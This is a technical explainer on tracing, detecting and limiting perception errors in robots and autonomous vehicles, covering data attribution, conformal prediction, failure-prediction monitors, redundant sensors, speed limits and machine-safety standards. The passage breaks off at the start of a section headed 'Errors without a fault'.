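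Some shortcuts improve a classifier's score on the training data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect of being cancerous, so a classifier that uses the ink scores better on such pictures than one that ignores it, and every well-trained copy should learn the shortcut. In underspecification, by contrast, several rules fit the data equally well, and the random seed can determine which one a copy learns. D'Amour and colleagues found that in language models, the seed alone strongly affected how far a model relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

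An investigator could retrain the detector with, say, ten different random seeds. If nine copies miss the same worker, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the design. If only one does, the error was possible with that data but unlikely, and a list of training images can't fully explain it. But retraining a large model ten times is expensive, and probably only the manufacturer has the data.

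### Influence functions

A more direct way to trace an error to the training data is to ask how the model's output would have changed if one training example had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this, but a dataset of a million images would require a million training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a technique from statistics, to modern machine learning. They use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example.

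The method calculates what would happen if a training example z counted very slightly more in the average loss. The influence of z on the loss for a test example is

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where θ̂ are the trained weights. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how z pushes on the weights, and the gradient for the test example describes how its loss responds when the weights move. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the training data resist a change in each direction. Removing z from n examples is the same as reducing its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n.

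For a model with a single weight, the gradients and H are single numbers. If the test gradient is 2, the training gradient is −3 and H is 0.5, then I = −2 × (1/0.5) × (−3) = 12. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one should lower the test loss by 0.012, so the example slightly hurt the model on this test case. If H were 5, the other examples would constrain the weight more tightly, and the effect would be a tenth as large.

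Koh and Liang used the method to trace an error they had deliberately caused. They took records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 young children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a linear classifier on the remaining records to predict readmission, and it made many errors on children in the test set. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when they computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

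The training images that most influence an error need not resemble the image the model got wrong. When Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. Someone who searches the training data for similar images could therefore miss important examples.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

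The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a convolutional network, but the network had only 2,616 weights.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates on a wider range of networks by removing training examples, retraining, and comparing the real effects with the estimates. For a tiny network, the estimated and real rankings of examples had a correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

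Basu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to curvature. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the trained weights, which works only if the loss surface curves gently, and they measured sharper curvature in deeper networks. Large networks also require an approximation of H⁻¹, which adds error. The quality of the estimates varied between test examples, so a method that worked for one error may not work for the next. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results for single images.

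Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reply that the reason for this fragility is still unclear and re-examine the procedures for checking the estimates. If retraining is itself noisy, a low correlation between the estimates and the retraining results may partly reflect that noise.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) shows that the usual influence estimate can be inaccurate for a whole group of training examples, because removing the group can change the weights substantially. Adding up the scores of single examples also ignores how the examples interact and, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), counts near-duplicates too heavily. Robot datasets often come from video, so they contain many near-duplicates. The 50 most influential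 images could all come from four seconds of footage from one camera.

### What newer attribution methods achieve

Until recently, data-attribution methods could at best predict how models from a given training procedure would behave on average. After an accident, investigators need to know about the specific model the robot was running, because training with another random seed might have produced a model without the error. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a method for a single model that calculates the gradient of the final result with respect to the weight of each training example by differentiating through the training run.

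In one test, the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the data used to adapt Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting test losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC largely overcomes the inaccuracy that Basu, Pope and Feizi found, at least for small changes to the data. The MAGIC paper also covers image models.

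The main remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs a lot of computation when researchers study many test cases individually, and proposes a way to estimate the scores for all of them together with less. The computation per case matters less for a single serious accident, but investigators would still need the training data and probably an exact record of the training run.

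Researchers can test such a ranking by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes training examples with deliberately altered facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The team removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered fact and retrained the models, which then repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods had chosen the examples to remove. False facts are easier to trace than a detector's weakness in dim light, because a few sentences state each fact directly, while the weakness may depend on thousands of images that contain no errors.

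For a missed object, an investigator would also have to supply the correct box and label, as with attribution maps. The result is a ranked list of images, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

### Groups of similar failures

Another approach starts with many errors and doesn't need the training data. Slice discovery algorithms search a labelled test set for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in three steps.

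1. A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers.
2. An algorithm groups images that are alike in content, in correct label and in the model's output, so that errors of the same kind tend to end up together.
3. Domino looks for a phrase whose numbers match what sets the group apart.

In tests, Domino correctly identified 36% of 1,235 groups that the researchers already knew about, which was better than earlier methods did.

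Finding a group is useful only if people interpret it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups from two slice discovery algorithms and asked them where an object detector did badly. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants still had difficulty forming hypotheses from the groups.

One reason such hypotheses go wrong is that the images in a group usually share several things. If an algorithm returns a set of missed pedestrians who are mostly carrying umbrellas at night, an engineer may well blame the umbrellas. Error rates for each combination could look like this:

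| | With umbrella | Without umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 30 of 100 missed | 29 of 100 missed |
| Day | 5 of 100 missed | 4 of 100 missed |

In this invented example, darkness makes a large difference and umbrellas make almost none. Pictures of missed pedestrians alone could not show this, because the comparison also requires pedestrians the detector found.

A classifier can also do badly on a small group of images by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in their random seeds, and compared their accuracy on different skin types. On one type, with 437 images, the variation in accuracy between classifiers was consistent with chance. On another, with 798 images, it seemed systematic, but they describe this result as exploratory. An algorithm that searches hundreds of groups will find some on which the classifier did badly by chance,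 so engineers should test a suspected condition on new images before acting on it.

Confirming that an error recurs under a particular condition is useful even if nobody knows how the error arose in training. For example, a warehouse manager who learns that a detector misses far more people at night can improve the lighting.

### Which sensor reveals the cause?

Some researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis of robot failures. These diagnoses are hard to check because the true cause of a real failure is rarely known. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, avoided this problem by creating failures in simulation. They made a robot arm fail to find an object (by hiding it or dimming the light, for example), drop it (by weakening the grip, increasing the weight or reducing friction), or fail to place it (by closing, filling or moving the container). They then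 trained classifiers to identify the cause from each sensor's recordings.

Three checks guarded against misleading cues. The classifier's accuracy had to fall to chance when the labels were shuffled. It also had to keep most of its accuracy with new camera angles and appearances. The training and test failures had to come from different simulation runs, so that near-duplicates could not appear in both.

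| Failure | Sensor | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not found | Camera | 91% | 32% | 81% |
| Object dropped | Camera (best classifier) | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Object dropped | Force and gripper sensors | 99% | 35% | Not applicable |
| Object not placed | Camera | 99.8% | 40% | 61% |

The result for placement was the highest but failed the camera test. One of the causes moved the container, and the diagnostic classifier had learned to use the container's position in the picture as a shortcut feature.

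Part of the contrast between camera and force data comes from the simulator, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction but do show when an object is blocked from view or a room is dark. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. Pathak and Krishna acknowledge this, and they present 55% as the level at which their image classifiers stopped improving, not as a proven limit. Still, a manufacturer that keeps only video could lose the evidence needed to tell whether a failure came from a perception error or a slippery object.

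Vision-language models made little use of the evidence in the images. Six open models received eight frames from each failure and chose a cause from a list. None did better than always guessing the most common cause of a dropped object. One model chose "cannot be determined" for all of these failures when it was the last option, but almost never when it was the first. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

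When Pathak and Krishna instead supplied the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than guessing, with accuracies of 46% to 54%. When a sentence stated the relevant fact about the scene, two models also chose the right cause for 90% to 100% of failures to find an object. They could apparently connect the fact to a cause but not extract it from the pictures. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

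### Detecting failures across robots

An automated system has to notice a failure before it can explain it. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect failures. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they created failure examples from successful attempts, producing a dataset of over 36,000 examples. In simulation they altered the robot's movements, and for real recordings they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one. On three sets of real recordings, Guardian correctly judged 77% to 86% of actions. When Guardian checked a real robot's work and prompted it to try again, the robot stacked cups successfully in 11 of 20 disturbed attempts, up from 2 without a checker.

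The advantage mostly disappeared on a wider range of recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and tested whether 13 models could tell if each had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Guardian scored 63%, the same as the general model it was built from. Without two sources that came from Guardian's developers, Guardian scored 60% and the general model 64%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored highest, at 77%.

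Navasardyan and colleagues then examined errors by hand, mostly those of the open model Gemma-4-31B-it. They could not tie the errors to the type of robot or to the task. The same model did well on some recordings of the same type of arm and badly on others. The researchers had the impression that models usually noticed when a robot had picked up the wrong object but often overlooked a missed grip or a slip. In one case the model reported success because the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, although two other views showed them still on the table.

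This inspection covered a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, so the robot and task may still matter. The sources also describe failures in different terms, so the team couldn't count them by type.

The team tested whether errors occur because the relevant detail is too small in the picture. Whether a peg is fully inserted, for example, may depend on a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace. They had a model choose the relevant region and cropped the pictures to it. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. The size of the detail therefore explains some of the errors, but apparently not most.

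### From diagnosis to retraining

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated diagnosis of a robot's failure to retrain it. A vision-language model analyzes recordings of a failed attempt and reports the earliest visible failure and the conditions that seem to have contributed. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator, varies those conditions, trains the robot's model on the variations and puts the retrained model back on the real robot.

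The diagnosis matched human annotations of both the stage and the cause in 69 of 80 attempts, and in 74 when the system had a second try. Four of the six remaining failures involved a slightly shifted camera and two a change in lighting. Both changes can cause perception errors, and a person watching the video could easily miss them too. Agreement with annotators is a weaker test than the one Pathak and Krishna used, because they had created the causes themselves and so knew what they were.

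Retraining based on the diagnoses raised the robot's success rate on four tasks from 26% to 90% under the conditions that had caused failures. This does not prove that the diagnoses were right, because Yu and colleagues also retrained the robot without them, varying the simulated scenes broadly instead, and success still rose to 77.5%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on knowing what had gone wrong.

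In the drawer task, for example, the original model failed every time the drawer faced an unfamiliar way, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it had learned movements tied to one orientation. The model succeeded in 85% of attempts after targeted retraining and 80% after retraining with broad variation. Their explanation is plausible, but the success of the targeted retraining adds little evidence for it because broad variation worked nearly as well.

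### What retraining can prove

The same problem would arise with the worker in the orange vest from the previous section. If the manufacturer adds 500 pictures of people in orange vests, retrains the detector and finds that it now detects the worker, the new pictures may be responsible. But the new seed may have made the difference, or any 500 extra pictures might have helped. A proper comparison needs several training runs of each kind, with results such as these:

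| Training data | Detectors that still miss the worker |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, with new seeds | 6 of 10 |
| 500 unrelated pictures added | 5 of 10 |
| 500 pictures of orange vests added | 0 of 10 |

With these invented figures, a manufacturer that retrained once without adding any pictures would have had about a four in ten chance of seeing the error disappear. The full comparison shows that the vest pictures help, but not that a lack of them caused the original miss. Pictures of orange crates or of people in dim light might have worked equally well, since the miss required the vest, the crates and the poor light together.

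A failed repair can also help narrow down the cause. If the detector still misses the worker after training on thousands of varied pictures of orange vests, a shortage of such pictures probably isn't the whole explanation.

An engineer who suspects that the detector learned to treat orange as a sign of crates could test this by removing the pictures it could have learned this from, then retraining with the original seed and several others. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, similarly compares models trained with and without a group of examples. The paper describes the result as how the model would have differed, not as a causal account of a single case. For one accident, the engineer would also have to run the retrained detector on the original sensor data and check whether the machine would then have moved differently.

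## How can a robot avoid acting on a confident error?

Engineers can make perception errors less dangerous without finding out why they happen. They can add a safety margin based on the detector's past errors, or use evidence and limits that don't depend on the detector. But most of these protections slow the robot down or make it stop more often.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the errors a model made on examples with known answers, whatever confidence it reported. Engineers run the model on N examples that they kept out of training and calculate an error score U for each. To limit failures to a share ε of new cases, they sort the scores and choose the margin

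$$\hat{q} = U_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where U_(k) is the k-th smallest score and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than N, there are too few examples to set any finite margin.

Suppose the score is the distance that the sides of a box must move outwards to cover the real object. Nine test objects need 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 30 cm. For ε = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the engineers enlarge every future box by the eighth-smallest score, 14 cm, on each side. If a new object comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case 14 cm is enough.

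The same method can produce a set of labels instead of one. Here the score is 1 minus the softmax score of the correct class. If the margin is 0.97, the set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.03. In the earlier example, the softmax scores were 0.936 for pedestrian, 0.047 for cyclist and 0.017 for car, so the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, and the planner must choose a movement that is safe for both. If the correct label isn't one the classifier can choose from, the set can't include it.

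Strict limits need many examples. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the margin equals the largest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes surgical robot alarms in which each threshold is the largest score from 19 successful runs, so one unusual run can determine it.

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the test examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. A margin set with daytime examples may be too small at night. Neighbouring frames from one video also break the assumption, because a hundred of them contain little more information than one. The 80% is an average over all objects, so, like a good calibration figure, it can hide much worse results for a rare group such as wheelchair users.

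### A walking robot with enlarged boxes

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot that navigates rooms with chairs in them. An extended version of the paper (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail and reports further tests.

The robot's planner uses what the robot detects to choose a path, and that path determines the angles from which the robot views the chairs. Even in a familiar kind of room, the robot may reach viewpoints that were rare in the calibration data and from which the detector does badly. A test on stored images would not reveal this problem. The method addresses it by giving each room a single score, taken from its worst viewpoint.

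1. Simulate 400 rooms, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs.
2. In each room, run the detector from 400 sampled robot positions. Find the smallest enlargement for which its boxes cover the visible parts of the chairs from every position.
3. Take the required quantile of the 400 room scores.
4. Enlarge every box by that amount when the robot is working.

For a limit of 15%, the enlargement was 0.75 metres on each side. When Mei and colleagues averaged over viewpoints instead of taking the worst one, the enlargement was only 0.05 metres. With averaging, the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space more often than the limit allowed, at every limit they tested.

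Unlike expected calibration error, the score accounts for missed objects. The method uses the detector's 15 most likely boxes. If none of them is near a chair, the method has to enlarge one of them a lot to cover it, which raises the score of the whole room.

Boxes enlarged by 0.75 metres would leave little space to walk, so the robot treats a place as occupied only if every observation so far has marked it as occupied. This is safe as long as the guarantee holds in that room, because the enlarged boxes then cover the chairs from every viewpoint, so no observation marks a chair as free space. The planner keeps to known free space and rejects any movement that would make a later collision unavoidable.

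In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. On the physical robot, walking at about 0.4 m/s through 30 arrangements of chairs, the method kept the robot safe in 90% of trials, while the averaging version hit a chair in half of them. At 1.5 m/s, the robot collided in 3 of 15 rooms with the method, compared with 10 of 15 with the averaging version. Three collisions in 15 rooms is 20%, above the 15% limit, but a robot with a true collision rate of exactly 15% would have three or more about 40% of the time. With the method, the robot reached its goal in only 8 of the 15 rooms.

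### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers obstacles that stay still, in rooms like those used for calibration. Mei and colleagues leave moving agents to future work, so the method doesn't yet cover a person walking towards the robot. The guarantee also covers only what is in view, and relies on the planner to keep the robot out of places it has not observed.

A limit of 15% of rooms is also far too loose for a machine that could injure someone. The calculation is stricter than the simple formula above, because Mei and colleagues want 99% confidence that their set of rooms was not a lucky one. With 400 rooms, they have to aim for about 11% to guarantee 15%. By this stricter calculation, a limit of 0.1% would take about 4,600 rooms, and the worst room would determine the enlargement.

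Larger margins can also stop the robot from doing its job. When the simulated chairs stood at an angle, the upright boxes fitted them badly and the enlargement rose to 1.10 metres, which sometimes left the robot stuck. Mei and colleagues then replaced the boxes, which had caused much of the problem, with a model that estimates the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. They calibrated the distance below which a point counts as occupied. With this model, the robot reached its goal at least 40% more often, with no loss of safety.

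### Planners that take uncertainty into account

A planner can also use the perception model's uncertainty directly. For each nearby vehicle, a prediction model outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread. The planner then avoids the areas where each vehicle is likely to be.

Suppose the predicted position of another vehicle has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction. A circle that contains the vehicle's true centre with 95% probability has a radius of 1.22 metres. The planner enlarges this circle to allow for the size of both vehicles. If the model is overconfident and the true standard deviation is 1 metre, the original circle contains the centre only 53% of the time, but the planner still treats everything outside the enlarged circle as safe.

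*On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, 2024), a study by the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute, compared two prediction models with the same planner. Trajectron++ receives only the positions and movements of other road users. HAICU also receives the full list of class scores for each road user, which a planner acting only on the top label, as in Tempe, discards. HAICU's predictions were clearly better, but the plans were almost the same. The average distance between the planned and the real path was 0.449 metres with HAICU and 0.454 metres with Trajectron++.

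The test was unlikely to show a larger difference. It put the car back on its recorded path after every step, so a bad decision had no consequences. The car also would not have met most of the vehicles whose paths Trajectron++ predicted wrongly.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, repeated the comparison in a simulator where the car's decisions carry over and other vehicles react. They added a simple model that assumes every vehicle will keep its present velocity. These are the results for predictions eight seconds ahead:

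| Prediction model | Progress compared with a human driver | Time to collision | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 1.2 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.68 | 2.5 s | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 0.77 | 1.7 s | 0.72 |

Shah and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that such a planner depends more on the quality of the predicted probabilities than on the accuracy of the single best path. The simulator provides no class scores, so HAICU ran without the input that distinguishes it, and the two learned models had the same expected calibration error, 0.13. The constant-velocity model had by far the worst probabilities of the three, yet the planner drove better with it than with Trajectron++. The choice of prediction model clearly affected the driving, but calibration may not be the reason.

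They also multiplied HAICU's predicted variances by a constant. At a quarter of the original values, progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and the time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds, as expected from a less cautious planner. But at five times the original values, the time to collision also fell, to 2.0 seconds, so increasing the predicted uncertainty did not make the planner safer. The standard errors were around 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

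Cao, Chen and Wang (2024), in *CCTR*, give more direct evidence that calibration matters. They matched the spread of predicted paths to the real errors and report that motion planning improved by 17% to 46% over other methods. Planners can also slow a robot down where its movements are hard to predict. Simulated robots that did this in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) reached all their intermediate goals safely, although the formal guarantee covered only one step at a time.

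All these planners need detections. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no predicted path for that person and no area to avoid, and object detectors don't normally output the probability that something undetected is ahead.

### Predicting that a task is about to fail

Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations often have no separate object detector whose boxes could be enlarged. Engineers can instead monitor the whole task and raise an alarm if it seems likely to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that combines two signals.

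FIPER uses two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It compares a network with fixed random weights to a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. The outputs differ on unfamiliar images because the second network was not trained on them. The other signal measures the uncertainty of the robot's model. FIPER draws between 30 and 256 possible movements for the same moment and measures how scattered they are, allowing for a few distinct options, such as going round an obstacle on the left or the right.

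FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals have been high over several recent steps. Römer and colleagues also tried an alarm that needs only one of them. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks, mostly under altered conditions such as blocks of a different size.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |
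| Both signals | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |

The 91% comes from a threshold with no guarantee. The conformal thresholds were set for false alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but the actual rate was 13%. Their guarantee applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions. No row has a guaranteed detection rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing one would require recorded failures or assumptions about what future failures will look like.

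Confident errors may be the hardest failures for FIPER to detect. If the model mistakes a hand for the object the robot should pick up, it may generate nearly identical movements towards the hand every time. The second signal then stays low, and FIPER raises no alarm because it requires both signals to be high.

How much an alarm is worth depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of runs that fail, the probability that an alarm is correct is

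$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of failures detected and FPR the share of successful runs flagged. Suppose a robot attempts 200 tasks a day and fails at 10 of them. With the rates in the first row of the table, it would stop correctly about 9 times and needlessly about 67 times, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. If it failed at half of its tasks, 72% would be right.

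Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used recorded failures to limit missed failures and false alarms at the same time. They labelled 3,180 task attempts, marking when each failure became apparent, and trained a small network to predict failure from the robot model's internal activations before that moment. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. If the data can't support the requested rates, the method returns no alarm threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target.

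When the method did return a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of these runs and the limit on missed failures in 57% to 90%. Podolinsky and colleagues describe these shares as trends because they come from at most 14 runs. An older calibration method met its false alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. The newer method is a clear improvement, but an engineer still can't rely on its limits when the robot performs a task it has not been tested on.

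### Checks that do not depend on the detector

Another type of sensor may work where the camera fails. For example, radar can still measure distances when direct sunlight blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that several sensors may not be enough if their faults are related. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. Wear in a sensor can also combine with bad weather to produce readings that look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

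A robot can check for obstacles without classifying them. Lidar measures distances to surfaces, so a program can find points above the ground in the robot's path, whether they belong to a mattress, an elephant or a person pushing a bicycle. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that combines lidar checks with tests of whether an object's reported motion is physically plausible. The monitor checks for errors in distance and speed, and needs much less computation than a second perception system.

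Label-free detection protects people only if the planner acts on it. The lidar in Tempe detected the pedestrian repeatedly, but the system treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Label-free detection also works poorly on objects that return few lidar points. In San Francisco, the pedestrian lay so close to the car that its lidar could hardly detect her. Without a label, a robot also can't tell a drifting plastic bag from a stone, or predict that a child may run.

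A robot can also check whether its detections are consistent over time. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one place for ten frames but not in the eleventh, it has probably made an error. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used such gaps, and disagreements between the two images of a stereo camera, to find detector errors without labelled data. Its method can't find an object that the detector never detects, and checking for consistency over time doesn't reveal an error that repeats in every frame, such as the same wrong label.

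### Why two learned models fail together

How much a second model helps depends on whether its errors coincide with those of the first. Suppose a camera detector and a second system each miss 1% of obstacles, and each report a non-existent obstacle in 2% of clear scenes. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| The robot stops if | Obstacles missed | Needless stops in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
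| Either system reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both systems report an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.04% |

Stopping for either report makes misses a hundred times rarer and nearly doubles the needless stops. But if the errors have a correlation of ρ, both systems miss an obstacle with probability

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

where p is the failure rate of each. A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate to 0.02%. At 0.57 the rate is 0.57%, hardly better than one system alone.

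Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small image classifiers. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving the two networks different designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Extra training that penalised shared errors could remove the correlation but made the individual networks worse.

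The networks probably fail together because the same pictures are hard for both, and because separate training sets can contain the same shortcut features. If two companies adapt the same pretrained model, their networks have even more in common.

Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the images by how confident the two networks were. The correlation was 0.99 or higher where the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident. A second network of the same kind is therefore least useful against confident errors. The exact figures for the most confident outputs are uncertain because there were presumably few errors among them. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

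Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions made less correlated errors, but the errors were still far from independent. Camera, lidar and radar differ from one another more than those views do, so their errors may be less closely related. This is hard to prove, because Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much test data as showing directly that the whole system is safe.

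### Limits on speed and force

A speed limit reduces the harm from any error, including one that every sensor shares. A robot that moves at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at rate a needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², that is 1.31 metres at 1.5 m/s and 0.24 metres at 0.4 m/s, the two speeds of the walking robot described above. A late detection at the lower speed may still be early enough. If the robot hits someone anyway, its energy of motion is about 14 times lower. For robot arms, engineers can also limit the force, so that the arm gives way when it presses against something unexpected.

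These limits protect people from perception errors only if they don't depend on the same perception. Many robots could slow down near people and speed up when nobody is there, but if the detector misses a worker, the robot speeds up near that worker. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but makes the robot work slowly even in an empty hall.

### The cost of needless stops

In principle, a robot should stop whenever the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected harm from stopping. If a collision is as bad as C needless stops, it should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/(C + 1). For C = 10,000, that is about one in ten thousand, far below the thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5 that detectors commonly use. But detectors can output dozens of low-scoring boxes for every image, so a robot that stopped for all of them would hardly move. The rule also works only if very low scores are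 accurate.

Needless stops can be dangerous. Uber suppressed braking for one second in Tempe because it was worried about false alarms. Staff who have to restart a robot dozens of times a day may start to ignore its alarms or switch them off. Römer and colleagues suggest that the right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on the work. An early warning may justify more false alarms in surgery or shared assembly, but less so in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel is often harmless and someone has to check every alarm.

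Stopping isn't always safe for a robot. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a tunnel may block an ambulance. A legged robot can fall over if its motors switch off, and an arm that freezes while pressing on someone keeps pressing. A drone in flight has to find somewhere to land before it can shut down.

Alternatives to stopping usually require the robot to know what is around it. The Cruise car in San Francisco had located the pedestrian incorrectly, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop, try again or hand over to a person depending on the predicted type of failure. Their network gives three candidate types for each failure, and they propose responding to the riskiest. They have shown such corrections only in a few demonstrations, such as steering a gripper towards a mushroom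 it was about to miss.

Engineers can reduce the problem by making sure in advance that the robot can always stop safely. The planner in "Perceive With Confidence" does this by rejecting movements that would make a collision unavoidable. For a walking robot among chairs, standing still is nearly always safe. But a car on a motorway would need a free stretch of hard shoulder within reach at every moment, and would have to rely on its perception model to find one.

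## What do machine-safety rules require of learned perception?

Machine-safety rules require evidence that a safeguard, such as the stop that keeps a robot arm from hitting someone who approaches, will rarely fail. Engineers have long produced such evidence for switches, relays and light curtains, but they have no generally accepted method for producing it for trained perception models. As of December 2026, it is unclear which of these models European law requires an outside body to check.

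### How engineers show that a protection is reliable

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. List the hazards, such as an arm that could crush a worker.
2. Remove each hazard by design where possible, for example by limiting the arm's force.
3. Assign a safety function to each remaining hazard, such as stopping the arm when a person comes within reach.
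4. Decide how reliable the function must be, and show that its dangerous failures are rare enough.

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Engineers choose a level by considering how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made level d the default. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure is one that leaves people unprotected, so a needless stop usually doesn't count.

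Engineers calculate this rate from the machine's parts instead of running the finished machine for a million hours. If a part lasts 100 years (876,000 hours) on average before a dangerous failure, it has about 1.1 such failures per million hours, slightly too many for level d. Adding a second part and automatic checks can lower the rate. Manufacturers can estimate a part's lifetime by running many identical parts until they wear out.

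Software doesn't wear out, so the standard relies on how people develop it. Developers specify what the program must do, then review and test it against that specification. This works poorly for a perception model, because nobody can specify in pixel values what a person looks like, and reviewers learn little from reading millions of weights.

### Errors without a fault

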